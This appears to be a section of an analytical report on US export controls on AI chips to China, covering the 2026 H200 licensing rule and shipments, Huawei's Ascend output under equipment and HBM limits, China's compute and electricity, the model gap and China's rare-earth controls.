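Lutnick and Bessent were in a position to know, and their statements were awkward for the administration, since US officials had usually insisted that export controls protect national security and are not open to negotiation. But they were also defending a decision that many in Congress disliked, and a concession is easier to defend as part of a bargain. Lobbying by Nvidia could also have led to the decision. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had lobbied against the ban for months, arguing that it handed the Chinese market to Huawei, and he met President Trump a few days before the reversal.

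Neither government has published a text linking the two, so it is still unclear whether they were connected. The most plausible account is probably that the talks gave the administration a reason to do what Huang had already partly persuaded it to do. If it was a trade, China made very little use of what it got.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump went much further after meeting Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025. On 8 December he announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

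An H200 still needs a licence, but the rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It performs the same 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832, and reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it is well inside both limits. *BIS Reverses Course*, from the data-centre hardware installer Introl, lists the MI325X at about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,800, much closer to the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of around 8,000 gigabytes a second.

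The rule is the first of the three to count memory speed, which closes the gap that the H20 exposed. It does not count link speed, although the lab that tests the chips has to confirm that speed.

The most concrete of the several conditions BIS attached is a cap on volume. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, the American total for the H200 will stop rising, so the cap should stop rising too.

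The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. That is hard to promise while supply is tight. According to VectorShift's summary, Nvidia described cloud companies as sold out in November 2025 and listed memory and chip fabrication among the limits on supply. BIS says it will check the certifications routinely, but an outsider would struggle to establish which chips a busy TSMC production line would have made instead.

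The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The application must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose owners are. The sale must not breach the existing bans on military use.

An independent laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to America before sending them to China. The rule offers case-by-case review only to exports from the United States, and shipments straight from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. This detour lets the government collect its share through an import tariff, which is 25% according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. A tax on imports appears to avoid the constitutional ban on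 taxing exports, unlike the 15% arrangement.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia.

### How many H200s reached China

The US government granted the first H200 licence in February 2026, covering small amounts for specific customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from the programme when it published its annual report. By May, the government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

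The Chinese government was now the obstacle to sales. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them, according to a report in the technology publication The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Information also reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

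In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China had begun to grant import licences case by case, much as the United States was doing with exports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

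By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. AsiaOne attributes these figures to a few unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They also said small numbers of the chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia (2026) reports that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $0.9 billion. Those shipments brought in $2.4 billion the following quarter. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip including its share of the rest of the server. Even if Nvidia charged only $25,000 per chip, the two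 quarters' revenue would account for at most about 130,000 chips.

At that price, 600,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stockpile, in which case it did not yet count as sales to China. Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong through buyers elsewhere, or the estimate may be too high. Whichever explanation is right, far fewer than 600,000 were installed in mainland data centres, and reported deliveries total tens of thousands.

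On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about his private life. The company set up a committee to oversee national security and export-control compliance the same day, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may have wanted to avoid political trouble at home, or seen little point in shipping chips that Beijing would not let in.

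### The case for selling

The simpler of the two main arguments for allowing sales is financial. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and the US government would collect a quarter of the value of any H200 sold. Supporters usually add that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

Nvidia's results weaken that last point. The $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026, and that total had more than doubled in a year. Its research spending rose 64% to $7.1 billion in the quarter before, when China was contributing almost nothing. Nvidia would like another $50 billion a year, but it has grown without it. While production is at capacity, selling chips to China may also mean selling fewer to other customers.

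The argument about software is better. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Chinese chipmakers have a harder time winning customers at home and abroad. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

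Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware and the software that comes with it, despite four years of controls and a government that would rather they bought Chinese products. The best evidence is what they order when they are free to buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, according to AsiaOne. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, over fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in the best quarter for those sales.

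The Chinese government can limit this dependence, however. It has tried to allow H200 imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving the market for running models for Chinese suppliers. If it succeeds, Huawei and others will keep a large protected market in which to improve, and American chips will meet the remaining demand until they do. China would then get the computing power without much of the lasting dependence that was supposed to justify the sales.

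### The case against selling

Opponents point out that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server was selling for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Blackwell servers, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Companies would not pay such prices if they had good alternatives, and the H200 has abilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, particularly for training.

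The size of the concession matters here. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, which criticises the policy, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, and by TPP the ratio is 6.7. Take one company that uses its full American allowance of 100,000 chips in a single cluster. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a fairly normal rate for training, they perform:

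100,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Over 100 days that comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶. A single Chinese buyer could therefore carry out a training run more than three times that threshold. Doing so in the same time with H20s would require about 670,000 of them.

The US has justified the controls partly on military grounds from the start. BIS said in 2023 that it was extending them to weaker chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. There is some direct evidence that China's armed forces buy American chips. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 different AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American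 companies, including Nvidia. Huang has replied that China's military would not rely on technology that Washington could cut off at any time.

Those records give more reason to worry about intermediaries than about the H200. An army that needs a few hundred chips can usually get them whatever the export rules, and a cap on volume does not stop orders that small. Controls have a better chance of limiting the very large clusters that train leading models, because 100,000 chips and the power station to run them are hard to hide. The stronger form of the military argument is therefore that a Chinese company could train a better model on legally purchased H200s and the armed forces could then use that model. Screening the company's customers, as the January 2026 rule requires, does little to prevent this once the company releases the model or the government asks for it.

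The United States can tighten its licence policy again, as it did with the H20, but it cannot take back chips already in China. Those chips will keep working for years, like SMIC's chipmaking machines. The United States has leverage only as long as China needs more chips or support, and China is spending heavily to shorten that time.

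## China's own AI chips under equipment and memory controls

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose Ascend chips train and run AI models. Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. Much of the gap exists because Chinese factories lack the best machines for making processors and have only begun to make HBM, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The United States and its allies restrict exports of both the machines and HBM.

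### Why older machines need several passes

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can focus:

smallest pitch = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The best lithography machines in Chinese factories cannot print the finest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip in one exposure. That wiring has a pitch, the distance from one line to the next, of roughly 40 nanometres, because the "7" is the name of a generation and no longer a measurement. The Chinese factories' machines are immersion tools, which use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The smallest pitch they can print in one exposure is about 71 nanometres. ASML's standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of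 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print a pitch of about 20 nanometres.

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed one. SMIC therefore splits each fine pattern into parts. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a new light-sensitive coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Finer patterns need three or four rounds.

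If a layer needs four exposures, a lithography machine can finish that layer on only a quarter as many wafers a day, and the factory needs more etching and film-laying machines for the extra steps. Each round of patterning is also another chance for a speck of dust or a tiny misalignment to ruin the chip. Suppose that 1% of chips fail at each exposure and that ten layers need the finest patterns. About 90% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer (0.99¹⁰), compared with about 67% with four (0.99⁴⁰).

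Large chips suffer most, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area in square centimetres)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, applies this reasoning to a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

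This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The older 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. With the defect rate from the phone example, yield would rise from 18% to 35%, and each wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies. But a smaller die has less room for circuits, and SMIC cannot compensate by packing them more tightly. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, so the substitution time for this chokepoint is at least four more years.

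### The other tools

A chip factory also needs machines that lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result, and it needs more of these machines when it uses repeated patterning. The United States began controlling the most advanced of these tools in October 2022. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. It also added controls on repeated-patterning techniques and on tools that can be used for both old and advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service.

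The tool controls have had large gaps. In September 2025, CXMT was still not on the Entity List and could buy American equipment. Some factories that make chips for Huawei were also not on the list. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, was on a BIS list of pre-approved buyers until December 2024. BIS also takes months to write a rule, so Chinese companies that expect one can stock up on machines.

SMIC reported a total capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The total covers every kind of chip, and SMIC does not publish a separate figure for its 7-nanometre-class lines.

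By a rough calculation, making the Ascend 950 in 2026 would take less than 1% of SMIC's total capacity. At a 35% yield, a standard 12-inch wafer gives about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year, which would take about 43,000 wafers. However, most of SMIC's lines cannot make such chips, and those that can are also needed for phone processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly low share of its capacity because smaller phone chips were better business. Huawei could therefore have more Ascend processors made at the expense of phone chips if it had enough memory for them.

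### The HBM limits and the stockpile

The December 2024 rule also stopped foreign companies from selling HBM to China without a licence. It covers memory stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every HBM product on the market at the time exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung. Memory already packaged with a processor is not covered, so Nvidia could keep shipping the H20 until April 2025.

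Under the rule, Huawei can no longer legally buy the stacks, and Chinese memory makers have trouble getting the equipment to make them. HBM makers etch thousands of tiny vertical holes through each memory chip and fill them with metal to connect the layers. According to Epoch, the United States restricts exports of the tools that fill the holes and some of those that etch them. The machines that thin, cut and bond the chips are mostly free of controls.

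Chinese companies bought heavily before the HBM limits took effect. Epoch estimates that they built up about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in late 2024. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the stockpile was enough for:

13 million × 16 ÷ 128 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Huawei used much of it in 2025, and Epoch expects the rest to run out in 2026. Huawei also got some of the 910C's processors from abroad. It obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, in breach of US controls, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. The 910C therefore relied heavily on TSMC and Samsung, even though it seemed to prove China's independence in 2025.

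CXMT is now expanding. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch uses, show the number of wafers it starts for HBM growing from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip. But according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei sells chips with what it describes as its own fast memory, but has not said who makes it.

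The shortage also affects prices. Chinese chipmakers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

### How many chips Huawei makes

SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch estimates 800,000 for 2025, compared with 4.5 million chips sold by Nvidia. The two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output may not be independent, because Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its other figures.

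Epoch worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and how many chips that memory would support. To compare computing power, it divided each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100. The 910C's peak speed is about 0.76 times that of the H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
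|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each and adds up to 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's total of 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so China's total output would be around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's.

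The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. The estimate for Chinese HBM may also be too high, given Downing's report. But if Huawei had made no chips with Chinese HBM, its share would fall only from 3.8% to about 3.3%. The total of 1.5 million chips also matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites.

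*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, makes the much stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch's figures do not support this. A hundredfold increase on 2026 would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled. Without that memory and the slower substitute in the 950PR, Huawei's output would be about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's. Epoch breaks this gap into two factors:

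73 (usable HBM) × 2.7 (computing power per gigabyte of HBM) ≈ 200

By 2028, CXMT's expansion should reduce the first factor to 11, but Epoch expects the second to rise to 9 as Nvidia moves to better chips. The gap would still be about a hundredfold, with Huawei at roughly 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Memory limits account for most of the gap now, but the lack of EUV machines will matter more as Chinese memory improves.

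Smuggling HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

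Chip output can also be fairly measured by how fast the chips can read memory. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Those shares are still small, but their difference from the peak-speed shares matters for running models, where memory is often the limit.

### DeepSeek's live traffic on the Ascend 950

A language model first processes the whole prompt, which mainly takes arithmetic, and then writes an answer, which mainly takes fast memory, the H20's strength. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for each step. The 950PR, for processing prompts, reads 1.6 terabytes a second from its slower memory, while the 950DT, for writing answers, reads 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than an H100. This lets Huawei save its scarce fast memory for writing answers.

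DeepSeek already uses these chips for paying customers. On 1 December 2026 it published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware, along with two hours of operating data. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These speeds are good for users, but they somewhat overstate the hardware's performance because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input.

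Revenue per card gives a better idea of how far behind the chip is. Each Ascend card earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, while a competing product earned 318 yuan, or 2.7 times as much, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码，披露线上运行数据* (2026). If the competing product is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek's software also supports, the practical gap is much smaller than the 6.75-fold gap in peak speed between the Ascend 950 and the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell model.

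Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks and weak software wastes much of their time. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. In a sign of progress, however, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

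### Horinger and China's electricity

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To reach this figure, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, which gave the power available to the servers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

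The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a fourth building should bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a fifth should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

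China makes do with less efficient chips partly by using more electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses four times the power. By Epoch's conversion rates, Huawei's system has 384 × 0.76 = 292 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's has 72 × 2.5 = 180, so Huawei uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity.

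At Chinese prices, that is a minor expense. Horinger's servers draw 170 megawatts, and some regions of China charged about $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025:

170 × 8,760 hours × $56 ≈ $83 million a year

Epoch estimates the site's construction cost at $6.4 billion. If more efficient chips cut the power bill by 60%, Huawei would save about $50 million a year, not counting cooling, which is less than 1% of the construction cost.

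China has more than enough power for the chips it can make, although *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says the country's huge build-out of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States.

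More electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of memory, but power would become a bigger advantage if China could make many more chips. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Running that one year's output at Horinger's efficiency would take 25 to 38 gigawatts, though newer chips should use less.

Linking more weak chips together also has drawbacks. Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192 chips joined by optical links, which Chinese companies make in large quantities. At that size, data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared connections that may be congested, and more parts can fail. Such a system can work well if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how often this happens.

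### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models seemed to be catching up to US models for most of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

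However, the gap between leading Chinese and American AI models widened during 2026. In early December, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). American companies held all of the top ten places.

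Part of that increase comes from a change in the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model does by itself. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by 7 and the top Chinese score by 1. Price comparisons have also shifted, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scoring 57 at about $1 a task and the Chinese GLM-5.4 scoring 42 at about $5.

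Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind American ones, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Limited access to chips is only one likely cause. American companies have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation. The gap in any single month should not be given too much weight, because Chinese developers earlier reached near-parity with far less computing power and could do so again.

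In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, RAND (2025) argued that comparing each country's best models misses much of the American advantage. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more people and companies, even if its rival's model is just as good.

### Have the controls sped up self-reliance?

China's ambition to lead in chips is older than the export controls, although critics say the controls pushed it to build the industry they were meant to hold back. In 2014 its government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. That year it also set up a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan, followed by a second of 204 billion in 2019. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, a few months before the October controls.

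China's 2014 plan already aimed at independence, before Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and began restricting Huawei in 2019. Those actions influenced some of China's later efforts, but it would have tried to replace Nvidia eventually whatever the United States did.

The controls mainly made Chinese companies want domestic replacements more urgently. A third state fund, set up in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, more than either of the first two. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms increased their research spending in response to the controls. Internet companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips will also find faults in Huawei's CANN software and help to fix them, whereas those with access to Nvidia have little reason to struggle with it. Epoch thinks this could improve Huawei's software faster than its hardware figures suggest, although it describes the process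 as only just beginning. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Supporters of the self-reliance argument often point to market share, which is a poor test because it rises automatically when imports stop. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two Chinese firms are gaining as Nvidia retreats, and some analysts expect domestic suppliers to take 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If a country makes one million chips and imports four million, its own industry has 20% of the market. If the imports end, that share rises to 100%, but the country gets 80% fewer new chips.

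Total computing power is a better test, since the controls exist to limit it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that their real target is advanced AI and that chips are only the means. By this measure, China is still far from self-reliance. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later, Huawei was producing about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, with the help of foreign memory. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed for the Global Times, still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck. His assessment carries some weight because the Global Times is a state newspaper that usually stresses Chinese progress.

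The critics' argument is much stronger against limits on finished chips than against limits on chipmaking tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while banning EUV machines and HBM makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. If the United States had banned only the chips, Huawei could have bought Korean memory, SMIC could have bought the machines to make better processors, and China's output of AI chips would almost certainly be much higher today.

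Tool controls can also push engineers towards methods that need fewer controlled tools. Huawei's main bet is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. The bonding machines it needs are mostly outside the controls, and China has long experience in packaging. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of these machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into each square millimetre and uses 41% less power.

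AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run hotter. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work (0.7²), but only about 1% of two-layer AI chips made from 800-square-millimetre dies would (0.12²). Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a TSMC process with about twice the transistor density of each Huawei layer.

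## China's rare-earth controls and the trade truce

China can withhold refined minerals from American manufacturers, much as the United States and its allies withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the best lithography machines from Chinese chipmakers. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makes almost all of the world's raw gallium. Beijing began to require export licences for some of these minerals in 2023. In spring 2025, new licence requirements stopped production at car factories on three continents within weeks. In a deal that autumn, the United States suspended one of its broadest export controls and China delayed further controls.

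### What the minerals do

Chipmakers use gallium for jobs that silicon does badly. They combine it with arsenic to make fast radio chips and with nitrogen to make switches that waste little power. These parts are useful in radar, phone networks and server power supplies. Gallium arsenide also turns electric current into light, so some lasers depend on it.

Germanium speeds up the silicon transistors in certain amplifiers, including those in optical transceivers. Fibre makers also add it to the glass core of optical fibres. This makes light travel more slowly in the core than in the surrounding glass, so light that hits the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core.

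The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Their best-known use is in magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest permanent magnets on the market. These magnets weaken as they get hot, and manufacturers prevent this by replacing a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium. Electric cars, missiles and industrial robots use these magnets, as do lithography machines, whose magnetic motors position the wafer to within a few nanometres.

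Chip factories need rare earths in other forms too. Etching machines carve wafers with a hot, reactive gas that would also eat away the machine's walls, so toolmakers coat the walls with yttrium oxide. Other machines fire charged atoms at a metal disc, called a sputtering target, to knock off atoms that settle on the wafer as a thin film. China's control list includes targets made with scandium, yttrium, terbium and several other rare earths.

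### Why refining is the chokepoint

Several countries mine rare earths, but the elements come out of the ground mixed together. To separate them, a refinery dissolves the ore in acid and stirs the solution with an oily liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. One round barely separates two neighbouring elements, so the refinery repeats it many times. If each stage multiplies the ratio of one element to the other by β, the minimum number of stages is:

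stages = ln(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln β

With β = 1.5, raising the ratio of one element to the other from 1:1 to 10,000:1 takes at least 23 stages. A working refinery needs far more, because it has to purify both elements, run continuously and repeat the process for each pair. Many plants have hundreds of tanks that take years to build and adjust, and their waste is costly to handle safely.

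A country needs refineries as well as mines to produce its own rare earths. The American company MP Materials owns Mountain Pass in California, the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, but until April 2025 it shipped much of its ore concentrate to China for refining.

Companies extract gallium during aluminium refining rather than mining it separately. Aluminium ore contains roughly 50 parts per million of gallium, which dissolves along with the aluminium, and a refinery can recover it with extra equipment. Chinese refineries installed that equipment, while most foreign competitors saw no profit in it at Chinese prices. Germanium comes mainly from zinc smelting and coal ash. A company that already runs a suitable refinery can therefore start producing either metal much faster than a new company could open a mine and build a rare-earth separation plant.

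### Licences and a ban, 2023 to 2025

MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, required export licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023, for several graphite products from that December and for antimony from September 2024. Antimony is a metal used in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition.

On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted HBM, MOFCOM extended its own controls with Announcement No. 46. One clause banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Under the other, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026), China would in principle not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check graphite buyers more strictly.

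Chinese antimony still reached the United States through other countries despite the ban. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to trade figures that Reuters reported. Neither country had been a major source before, and both were among the largest buyers of Chinese antimony. China could easily stop direct shipments but had much less control over what foreign traders did with their purchases.

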